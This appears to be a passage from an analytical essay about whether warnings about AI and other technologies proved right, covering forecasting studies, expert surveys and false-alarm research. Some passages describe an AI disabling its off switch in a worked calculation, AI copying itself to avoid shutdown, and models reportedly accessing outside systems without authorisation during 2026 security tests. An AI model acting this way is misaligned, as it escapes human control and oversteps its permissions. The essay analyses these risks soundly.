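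Bregman's example of someone who was right is Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted in 2021 that by 2026 hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots and AI agents would be doing tasks on the web by themselves. Both predictions came true, which is impressive, but picking one person who was right and one who was wrong tells us little about their groups. In the 1960s the same method would have favoured the sceptics, who could have pointed to Simon's failed chess forecast.

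Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, made a fairer comparison in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) by scoring 18 months of forecasts from several groups. The public and the superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on one difficult mathematics test by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

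Company leaders' obvious motive to exaggerate was a good reason to check their forecasts, though critics had often given it as a reason to ignore them. When Todd checked, he found that the leaders had exaggerated only a little and that the people with nothing to sell had made bigger mistakes.

Progress in 2026 also disproved much of what Ng said about timing. He was partly right that human-level AI would need new algorithms, because modern chatbots rely on a design from 2017. But that design came two years after his remark, not hundreds. By October 2026 OpenAI had published more than 700 papers solving hundreds of open mathematical problems. In November the research group METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Anyone who still expects AI to stall soon needs to explain why it hasn't already. Shouting at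 them doesn't help them do so, though Bregman admits in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* that he sometimes wants to shake people and ask whether they have "actually used it".

### Fast progress and extinction

Bregman goes further and argues that people who were right about progress deserve to be believed about catastrophe. *AI 2027*, a scenario whose lead author is Kokotajlo, describes AI killing most of humanity with biological weapons in 2030. Bregman cites an estimate that the world is running five months ahead of the scenario. But only the dates for its early part have passed, and that part is about how fast AI improves. The scenario could be accurate about 2026 and still be wrong about the catastrophe in 2030.

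Splitting the claim into three steps shows how much this matters. For AI to kill everyone in the next ten years, somebody has to build superhuman AI in that time, people have to lose control of it, and everyone has to die as a result. The chance of extinction is the product of the three probabilities, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. The figures below are invented.

| | Superhuman AI within ten years | People lose control of it | Everyone dies as a result | Chance of extinction |
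|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person in 2015 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| Same person in 2026 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Sceptic in 2026 | 80% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.016% |

The progress that Todd measured justifies a large increase in the first column, and that increase alone makes the worried person eight times as worried. The progress gives no direct evidence about the other two columns. The sceptic, who shares Marcus's doubt that AI could kill everyone, agrees completely with the worried person about the pace of progress but thinks extinction is 500 times less likely. Ridiculing people who expected AI to stall doesn't address that doubt.

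The two also agree on a 16% chance that people lose control. Losing it permanently would be an existential catastrophe by itself, whatever the figure in the third column. How likely that is depends on whether AI systems break their limits when they have the chance, as some did during security tests in 2026, and on whether anyone could switch them off.

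## Testing the charge that critics have not thought about it

People who worry about AI and sceptics often explain their disagreement by saying that the other side hasn't thought about it. In 2023 Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean published a survey of sceptics' arguments, sorted "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", and blamed the sceptics' lack of urgency on "a lack of education". In 2016 a ZDNET headline credited Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, with the advice "Ignore Elon Musk's AI fears—He's no computer scientist".

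The charge could mean any of three things, and only two of them would justify it.

| What may be true of the critic | How to check | Does it support the charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Has never met the standard argument | Ask what they have heard or read | Yes |
| Has met it but not engaged with it | Ask them to restate it in a way its supporters accept | Yes |
| Has engaged with it and remains unconvinced | Ask which step they reject, and why | No |

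Suppose a critic says that people can always turn off a dangerous AI. She may never have heard the argument that almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to avoid being turned off, or she may have dismissed it without much thought. But if she can state the argument as well as its supporters do and doubts that AI systems will pursue goals of their own, she has thought about it, and telling her to think harder doesn't address her doubt.

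People are sometimes right about subjects they have never studied, so even a justified charge shows only that somebody should explain the argument to the critic, not that the critic is wrong.

### What AI experts have heard of

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, checked how many experts know the ideas behind the warnings. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading AI conference. The 111 who took part rated their knowledge of four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

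One of the safety terms was *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. It is a central step in the usual argument for AI risk, yet 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. The figure was 58% for *scalable oversight*, which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (Field's summary gives this as the share who "had heard of" it, which makes the experts look more ignorant than they were.)

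This is the best evidence for the charge against sceptics, but it measures knowledge of vocabulary. An expert can understand why a machine might avoid being switched off without knowing what safety researchers call it. About 51% of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, although only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. So at least one expert in seven accepted something close to the idea without knowing the term.

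Experts who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the other experts. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

The numbers are too small to support much of that conclusion. By Field's percentages, about 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight, and 4 of them agreed about turning AI off. The sample included about ten AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. Suppose all ten were among the 26 and none of them agreed. Then 4 of the other 16 did, or 25%, and chance could easily produce the remaining gap between 25% and 41%. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety, so they may have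 been worried before they learned about it.

Sceptics could use the same survey to make this charge against the most worried experts, who knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, including the statistical methods behind it. Field attributes this to their interest in future systems rather than present ones. That may be right, but it is more generous than the explanation offered for the sceptics' gaps in knowledge.

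If scepticism came mainly from ignorance of the argument, reading the argument should make people less sceptical. Field randomly assigned each of the experts one of four passages to read. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. The experts' views moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the final questions, about 22 for each passage, which is too few to reveal a small effect.

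A talk at Harvard in March 2026 had a clearer effect on newcomers. The speaker was Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book that Marcus thought gave a weak account of how AI would kill everyone. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

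| Said they had known about the argument | People | Raised their estimate of the risk | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

So the argument does shift the views of people who are new to it, and has less effect on those who know it better. But a persuasive hour-long talk can do the same for a bad argument, as Cegłowski found on his drives home. The study's co-author was also the speaker, and the audience had chosen to hear him. Before the talk, the median guest already put the chance of catastrophe at around 50%, assuming nobody restrained the AI companies.

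The answers given before the talk are weak evidence against the charge. In this audience, people who knew little about the argument gave much the same estimates as people who knew a lot. But the audience probably included few informed sceptics, since people who know the argument well and think it is nonsense had little reason to attend.

### Forecasters who argued for months

Informed sceptics took part in two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and how to improve it. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which 169 forecasters spent June to October estimating risks to humanity. Some were experts on those risks and the rest were superforecasters. They had incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's predictions.

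The experts' median forecast of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion didn't materially change either group's forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree design research together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and gave them eight weeks in the spring of 2023 to read, make forecasts and argue with one another. The figures below are medians from the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

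| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms people in almost all economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

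The gap between the worried group and the sceptics shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group became less worried. That group still thought a catastrophe about 170 times as likely as the sceptics did, and many participants said their changes of mind had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard.

These sceptics had engaged with the standard argument. They put in more than twice as many hours as the worried group, and the institute found that each side could summarise the other's case well. One reader disputed this, pointing out that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics also expected powerful AI as confidently as the worried group did, so they hadn't failed to imagine it.

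The sceptics took as their baseline that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group took what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted for predicting the future. Both starting points are reasonable, and neither comes from a lack of thought.

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, while a negative result would reassure the other side. But the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, and most of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030.

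Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for why nobody in the tournament changed their mind. People may look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody can check their forecasts for decades. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people would be. If this explanation is right, a person can spend 80 hours on a question without considering it fairly. This applies to sceptics too, since nobody can check their forecasts for 2100 any sooner.

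Adversarial collaborations on any subject usually end without a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the participating scholars surveyed said someone had changed their mind, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a complicated answer.

### How good were their forecasts?

Another reader of the institute's results wrote that if an argument can't persuade a group of clever people with excellent forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough to justify a surprising belief about the future. By that reasoning, the fact that the sceptics remained unconvinced after hours of work would be evidence against the warning.

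The strength of that evidence depends on whether the superforecasters' skill extends to AI. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four about how well AI would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the results with the forecasts. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the progress that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

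Neither group predicted AI progress well, but the superforecasters did worse, even though they had thought about it carefully for months. This shows that how much people have thought about a question is weak evidence of whether they are right. But across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as clean energy and nuclear weapons, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

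The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters were more worried about human extinction, and found that they were neither more nor less worried than the others. So the results so far are no reason to trust one side's forecasts for 2100 over the other's.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that assumed each trend would continue. One of the harsher comments in Field's survey came from an expert who had read a passage predicting AI progress from a graph: "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." In the tournament, extrapolating trends worked at least as well as individual forecasters' judgment. But many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favored the formula, and no trend line can show whether a superhuman AI would obey anyone.

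### Where the arguments part

The forecasting studies covered fewer than 200 people, most of whom had agreed to months of argument, so the participants may have been unusually thoughtful. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first version December 2025) looks instead at what people say in public. It uses AI models to analyse interviews from 2018 to March 2026 on the Lex Fridman podcast, where many AI researchers and executives have appeared.

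The models broke each guest's opinion into a conclusion and its supporting premises, including unstated ones. They labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different guest and looked for conflicting premises. Some conflicts follow from others, so the models also identified the root disagreements, those that would remain if the rest were settled.

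| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests mostly disagreed about what AI will do and what will follow from it. Factual claims made up more than a third of what they said, but less than a fifth of their fundamental disagreements. If one side were simply uninformed about present-day AI, we would expect more of the disagreement to be about facts.

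One of the pairs is LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose views are far apart. LeCun argued on the podcast that superintelligence will arrive gradually, and that people will have their own AI assistants to block attacks by hostile AI, much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy argued that permanent control would require extremely complex software to run without a single error for a century or more, and that extinction would leave no second chance. They agree that extinction would be terrible and roughly agree about what AI can do now. They disagree mainly about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

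Each man therefore has a position on the other's main point, which makes it unlikely that either hasn't thought about it. But the method can't distinguish a guest who has considered and rejected an argument from one who has never heard it, because both would produce a conflict about cause and effect. The guests in most pairs were also never in the same room, so a conflict might have disappeared if one had asked the other a question. And AI models classified the disagreements. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they were checking whether the models had represented the guests' arguments accurately, not how the models had classified the disagreements.

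### "Why not just switch it off?"

The charge is easiest to test on a particular objection. In 2016 Eric Schmidt responded to the idea that AI could wipe out humanity by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He then asked whether they wouldn't turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues quote him and add that by 2023 he had come to see AI as an existential risk, though mainly because of what malicious people might do with it.

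Schmidt's questions contain an argument with three premises.

1. People will notice that an AI is dangerous while they can still stop it.
2. Whoever controls the switch will agree to use it.
3. The switch will work.

Conclusion: people can stop a dangerous AI by switching it off.

Wiener disputed premise 1 in 1960, when he argued that a fast machine might finish before its owners understood what it was doing. Premise 2 is doubtful if the AI runs a power grid or a payment system, because turning it off would itself cause a disaster. A company that turned off its AI could also lose its lead over competitors. Swoboda and colleagues point out that none of the leading AI companies joined the six-month pause that the March 2023 open letter called for.

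Against premise 3, they argue that a superintelligent AI would foresee an attempt to shut it down and might copy itself to other computers beforehand. This follows easily if the AI is as capable as they suppose, but we can infer little from it about current systems. The largest models need a lot of specialised hardware, so a copy couldn't hide on just any computer. In the magazine *Noema*, the neuroscientist Blake Richards and three co-authors make the related argument that an AI would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, and would therefore want to keep us alive. That is a good reason to doubt sudden extinction, but the AI could still have a reason to disable its off switch, since it could need people in general and be better off if none of them could turn it off.

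An AI can have a reason to avoid being switched off without fearing death or being told to survive. Suppose an AI runs Wiener's bottle factory for 100 days, makes 1,000 bottles a day and has no goal except making bottles. There is a 10% chance that the owner will switch it off halfway through. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to make 95,000 bottles (0.9 × 100,000 + 0.1 × 50,000). If it spends one day disabling the switch, it makes 99,000. An AI that is certain only bottles matter will therefore disable the switch.

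The same calculation works for almost any goal that takes time to achieve, which is what instrumental convergence means in practice. It doesn't work for a system that answers one question and stops, or one that doesn't pursue goals at all. In Field's survey, 37% of the experts agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives", and those who agreed also tended to think that we can always turn AI off. Some of them may never have heard the argument about off switches. But anyone who expects AI to remain a tool has a reason to reject that argument, and should be given reasons to expect AI to have goals, rather than the same argument again.

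The calculation also depends on the AI being certain of its goal. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues, mathematically models an AI that is trying to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose the AI is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. It has three options.

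- It can act without asking, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and leave the switch to the person, who allows a good action and stops a bad one. This is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The AI does best by leaving the person in charge, so nobody has to force it to. The person knows something the AI doesn't, and the AI benefits from that knowledge by letting the person use the switch. A serious answer to "Why not just switch it off?" is therefore that it might be possible to build an AI that lets us.

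The advantage of deferring shrinks as the AI becomes more confident, and people sometimes make mistakes. The table shows what happens if the person judges wrongly one time in ten, by stopping a good action or allowing a bad one.

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Acting without asking | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring to someone who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
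| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

An AI that is certain its action is good gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect judge, so any loss from waiting would be a reason to act alone. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, deferring stops being better than acting once the AI is 90% confident. If the action is good with probability *p* and the person is wrong with probability *e*, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*), so the AI should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

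That is a reasonable rule if the AI's confidence is justified. But an AI that misunderstands what people want could be just as confident, and it would then ignore the switch when people most need it. An AI that keeps learning about people will also tend to become more certain over time. The model therefore doesn't prove that a switch will work, but it shows that a working switch depends on the AI wanting what we want, knowing that it might have misunderstood, and expecting us to judge better than it does.

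Someone who asks about the off switch may well not know about any of this, but someone who laughs at the question may not either. The person laughing might be surprised to learn that the question led to research by someone who co-wrote a leading AI textbook.

### "Just keep it off the internet"

A similar suggestion is to keep a dangerous AI off the internet so that it can't reach anything important. This is good advice, and AI companies also advise it for their own systems. But in September 2026 Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration had connected some of its models to the internet during security tests, although the models had been told they had no access. The models got into real outside systems without authorisation.

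The incidents partly support the advice, because Anthropic believes they wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But isolation has to work every time. If a company runs 1,000 tests meant to be isolated, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a faulty setup, there is a 63% chance that at least one is connected to something it shouldn't be. The incidents don't settle the forecasters' question about AI avoiding shutdown, because Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to escape oversight.

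People also sometimes choose not to isolate a model. In a separate British government test in 2026, the testers deliberately gave one of the same company's models internet access, and it too took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Outside the laboratory, companies routinely connect their models to the internet because customers want services that need it, such as an AI that books flights and has to reach the airline.

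## Which objections proved right, and how to tell

Anthropic's models got onto the internet during security tests because a misconfiguration had already connected them. Whether this proved right the people who doubted that companies could isolate an AI depends on what they predicted. The incidents confirm that isolation sometimes fails, but they don't show that an AI would break out by itself.

An objection *proved right* if the harm the critic described occurred through roughly the mechanism the critic gave. To apply this test fairly, one should write down the claim as the critic made it, including any date or number, then ask four separate questions.

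1. Did the harm occur?
2. Did it happen in the way the critic described?
3. Was it about as large as the critic said?
4. Did the objection deserve examination at the time, even if it later turned out to be false?

An objection proved right if the harm it predicted occurred through the mechanism it described. The size of the harm should be judged separately, because people who opposed coffee houses or textile machines often named a real effect but exaggerated it. Whether an objection deserved examination depends on what people knew when they heard it. The Manhattan Project physicists were right to check whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, although the answer was no.

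### Vague claims look better afterwards

Suppose a critic says that driverless cars will "cause trouble in emergencies". If ten independent events would count as trouble, and each has a 20% chance of happening, the critic has an 89% chance of being right. A critic who names just one of those events has a 20% chance. The vague critic will usually look like the better forecaster, even though only the specific critic has told the engineers what to fix.

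The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 show how much the score depends on who interprets the claims. Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 as correct, or 127 of 147 in another tally. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to grade 172 predictions from one of Kurzweil's books. One group judged them true or weakly true 42% of the time and another group 30%, and just over a tenth of the judgements were "cannot decide". In a separate review of several futurists, Luu gave Kurzweil 7%.

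Even dividing a text into predictions affects the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, which makes Kurzweil half right if these are two predictions and wrong if they are one. The score also depends on how partial successes are counted. The State of AI Report (2026), an investor's annual review that grades its own forecasts, counted 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. Its accuracy is 53% if partial hits count for nothing, 59% if they count for half, and 66% if they count in full.

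People who dismiss objections can also reinterpret them. Zuckerberg, for example, recalled rejecting only the claim that false news had changed who won the 2016 election.

It is especially hard to tell whether a warning was right when people acted on it. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Americans spent an estimated $100 billion on this "Y2K" problem, and very little went wrong. Uenuma (2019), in *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke*, describes how it became a joke and notes that both those who had predicted disaster and those who had dismissed the risk could say the outcome proved them right. John Koskinen, who led the US government's preparations, was on a plane at midnight to show that flying was safe. He later said he wouldn't have taken the flight if nobody had done anything about the problem.

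The millennium bug warning should be judged on its claim that computers would fail unless they were repaired. Sceptics pointed out that South Korea and Russia had done little to prepare and had avoided serious problems. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argues that corrected software had spread worldwide and protected people who hadn't prepared, and that tests and code reviews had shown the faults were real. A few systems did fail on the day, including one at a video shop that produced a century's worth of late fees. The warning was right that unrepaired computers would fail, but nobody can say how much harm that would have caused.

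### Nine objections

In the table, *right* means an objection meets the standard above, and *wrong* means the evidence now contradicts it. An objection is *unproven* if the harm may already have happened but nobody has established that it did, and *open* if the harm could still happen. Two claims are about the pace of AI rather than a harm, so their verdicts depend on whether the prediction came true.

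| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars will hit people who cross in the wrong place | Right | Uber's software made no allowance for jaywalkers, and its car killed one |
| Driverless cars will block fire engines | Right | San Francisco's firefighters documented it repeatedly |
| Driverless cars will get stuck when traffic lights lose power | Right | Some did in December 2025, though most crossings went well |
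| Machines cannot drive safely | Wrong | Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers |
| False news on Facebook changed who won the 2016 election | Unproven | Nobody has found such an effect, but a very small one would have been enough |
| Social media harms the mental health of children in general | Unproven | The best experiments tested adults and found small effects |
| AI will advance faster than experts say | Right | Experts gave low odds to progress that then occurred |
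| AI will stall | Wrong | AI improved rapidly after critics said in 2024 that it had peaked |
| AI will cause human extinction | Open | It hasn't happened, and fast progress doesn't settle whether it will |

Whether the objection about traffic lights proved right depends most on how it was worded. Axios wrote that broken lights "should be a routine problem" for self-driving cars, and they mostly were. The prediction that the cars wouldn't know what to do at a dark signal was therefore mostly wrong, because the trouble came from the backlog of confirmation requests. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published a comment pointing out that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. The size of the harm is also uncertain, because Waymo attributed the citywide gridlock mainly to the number of dead lights.

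For children, the dispute is largely about how much harm social media does. If it makes the average teenager very slightly unhappier, the claim in the table is right, but Haidt's explanation for a sharp rise in depression could still be wrong. It is much easier to establish that social media has harmed *some* children, and the Los Angeles jury decided that it had harmed Kaley.

The objection "Machines cannot drive safely" is easy to refute because it uses the word "cannot", so one company with safe cars is enough to disprove it. It still deserved examination, since nobody could have known the answer without letting the cars drive a very long way, and the Uber crash showed that at least one company's cars weren't ready.

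If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Any list of past extinction predictions will therefore contain only those that failed and those that are still open, whether or not the danger is real. Such a list is weak evidence that the next prediction is false.

### The warnings people remember

Four of the nine claims proved right, but that doesn't mean 44% of all such objections do. The three about cars are well documented largely because something went wrong and officials investigated it. If someone had worried that carnival costumes would confuse robotaxis, and the cars had driven normally, nobody would have written a report.

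Books about ignored warnings have the same problem. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, wrote *Warnings* (2017) with R. P. Eddy after noticing how often investigators find an expert who had predicted a disaster. Their examples include a seismologist who warned about the Fukushima nuclear plant and an accountant who warned about the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Clarke summarised the book in The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*. A reader, Ralph Gonzalez, replied that he could start a blog for every major city in the world, predict a severe economic downturn in each, and be right about a few without deserving to be called a genius.

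In 2001, the European Environment Agency published a more systematic collection, *Late lessons from early warnings*. Its 14 case studies cover dangers such as asbestos, whose effect on the lungs was first identified in 1898, decades before governments did much about it. The final chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, found that adequate information about a hazard often existed well before regulators took decisive action. Either it didn't reach the right decision-makers early enough, or they discounted it. But the collection includes only cases in which nobody acted on a warning in time. The editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. The agency later acknowledged the lack of false alarms and commissioned a study of them.

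### Counting true and false alarms

That study began as Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Hansen and Tickner's later version, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, appeared in the agency's second volume in 2013. The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk didn't exist. To judge the evidence, they used reviews by international bodies where they could, then national reviews, then journal articles.

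| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

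The four false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation, a disease of maize, and swine flu. The number is low largely because of how a false alarm is defined. Most people would call the fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism a false alarm, and it led some British parents to leave their children unvaccinated, but it isn't counted because no regulator restricted the vaccine. If all 11 alarms that regulators ignored were false, the total would be 15. If the 32 unsettled risks also turned out not to exist, it would be 47. The share of false alarms could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 53%, depending only on how these two groups are classified.

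Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the original study also called many uncertain risks "real". For example, it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and treated disputed correlations as proof of cause. Cox argues that such criteria can make even a nonexistent risk count as real, which would explain why the researchers found so few false alarms.

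The 88 cases are also a poor sample of warnings in general, because they came from lists by people who thought regulators had overreacted. Hansen and Tickner give good reason to distrust those lists, which included acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. But they go too far in concluding that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored dangers, because they didn't count all the precautions regulators took or all the dangers regulators missed.

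A study with the opposite conclusion has worse problems. In the unpublished manuscript *The Global Warming Alarm* (2011), Green and the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong collected 71 suggested comparisons to the alarm over global warming and kept 26. They report that none of the 26 alarms was accurate and that governments acted on 23, doing harm in 20 cases.

The statistician Andrew Gelman checked the two cases he knew about. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, Gelman (2013) explains that the study's coding of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, implies that breathing it saves lives. He had researched radon and believed that it caused several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. Hansen and Tickner classify it as a real risk. The two studies also disagree about mercury in fish, which Green called a "bad alarm" in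 The Gazette and Hansen and Tickner call real. Because researchers can score the same warning as true or false, their totals may reflect their standards more than the accuracy of the warnings.

The sociologist Allan Mazur had a better way of choosing cases. He took 31 public alarms about technology and health from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had catalogued by 1977, so he couldn't leave out alarms that people had since forgotten. He then judged them with a generation of extra evidence. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, reports that he found 18 valid and 13 mistaken. That is 58% valid, though with only 31 cases the figure could easily be off by 15 percentage points in either direction by chance. It is still evidence against the idea that public alarms are nearly always baseless. But it covers only alarms that became public controversies, and none resembled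 a warning about superintelligence.

A false alarm can also have deserved attention. In January 1976, 12 American soldiers fell ill, and one died, from a flu virus similar to the one that killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after vaccinating 40 million people because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease. Hansen and Tickner think the decision wasn't obviously wrong, even in hindsight. But officials could have taken the warning seriously without choosing the most drastic response. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed this.

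### Signs of a credible warning

Mazur compared true alarms with false ones. The true alarms more often came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from government officials or campaigners. They were also more likely to appear when the news wasn't already full of other health scares. How much journalists hyped a warning was unrelated to whether it was true. These are only tendencies. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* was valid, even though she was writing outside any research institution and soon after several other scares.

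Clarke and Eddy offer a much longer list, the "Cassandra coefficient", named after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. It covers the warning, the person giving it, the decision-makers and the critics. Users rate each of these four as high, medium, low or absent with the help of 24 factors (Washington Times, 2017). The factors Garber (2017) lists in a review of the book include that the event has never happened before, that nobody is clearly responsible for it, that decision-makers can't understand the data, and that the person giving the warning is unpleasant.

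Most of these factors help explain why people ignore a warning, but they aren't evidence of whether it is true. Suppose that 80% of the experts who correctly predicted disasters were unpleasant. If 80% of cranks are unpleasant too, then unpleasantness is no evidence of who is right. Clarke and Eddy drew their factors from warnings that came true, so they can't tell whether false warnings share them. For example, one factor is that the predicted event has never happened before. This is true of human extinction, but it is also true of every false prophecy of the end of the world.

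One expert in the book did persuade officials to protect a nuclear site. Bayesian Investor (2018), a blog, complains that the only apparent difference between this expert and the ignored ones was that this one was more confident, or maybe louder. If Mazur is right about hype, loudness may help a warning succeed without making it more likely to be true.

One of Clarke's criteria is more useful. According to MIT News, he told an audience at MIT that people with a real warning say they gave their data to other experts and asked them to "prove me wrong". Bluffers have more reason to avoid this, so asking for it is some evidence of honesty. But a crank can also boast that nobody has refuted him when nobody has tried, so the test should be whether a capable person looked for the mistake.

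### What the successful objections have in common

The three objections about cars that proved right each named a situation that was certain to arise. People jaywalk, fire engines answer calls, and traffic lights lose power. When a situation is certain to arise, the chance of harm depends only on how likely the system is to fail in it. The argument that AI could cause human extinction has several uncertain steps, so it can fail in more places.

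These problems were also familiar to people who dealt with them at work. Uber's test drivers met jaywalkers routinely, San Francisco's firefighters had to get past the cars, and its traffic officers knew what a signal failure involves. The European Environment Agency found that workers had the same advantage in other cases. Workers noticed asbestos illnesses before regulators recognised the danger. During Britain's outbreak of mad cow disease, slaughterhouse workers knew that people were ignoring the rules for keeping risky offal out of meat, but senior officials were unaware of it.

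But experience can mislead people too. Some asbestos workers argued that the material was harmless because healthy pensioners came to the firm's Christmas party. That was survivorship bias, since pensioners who had died or were too ill to travel weren't there. Workers are more reliable about what they can see happening, such as a car parked across a fire station's doors, than about a disease that takes decades to appear. This may be why Mazur's valid health warnings more often came from scientists.

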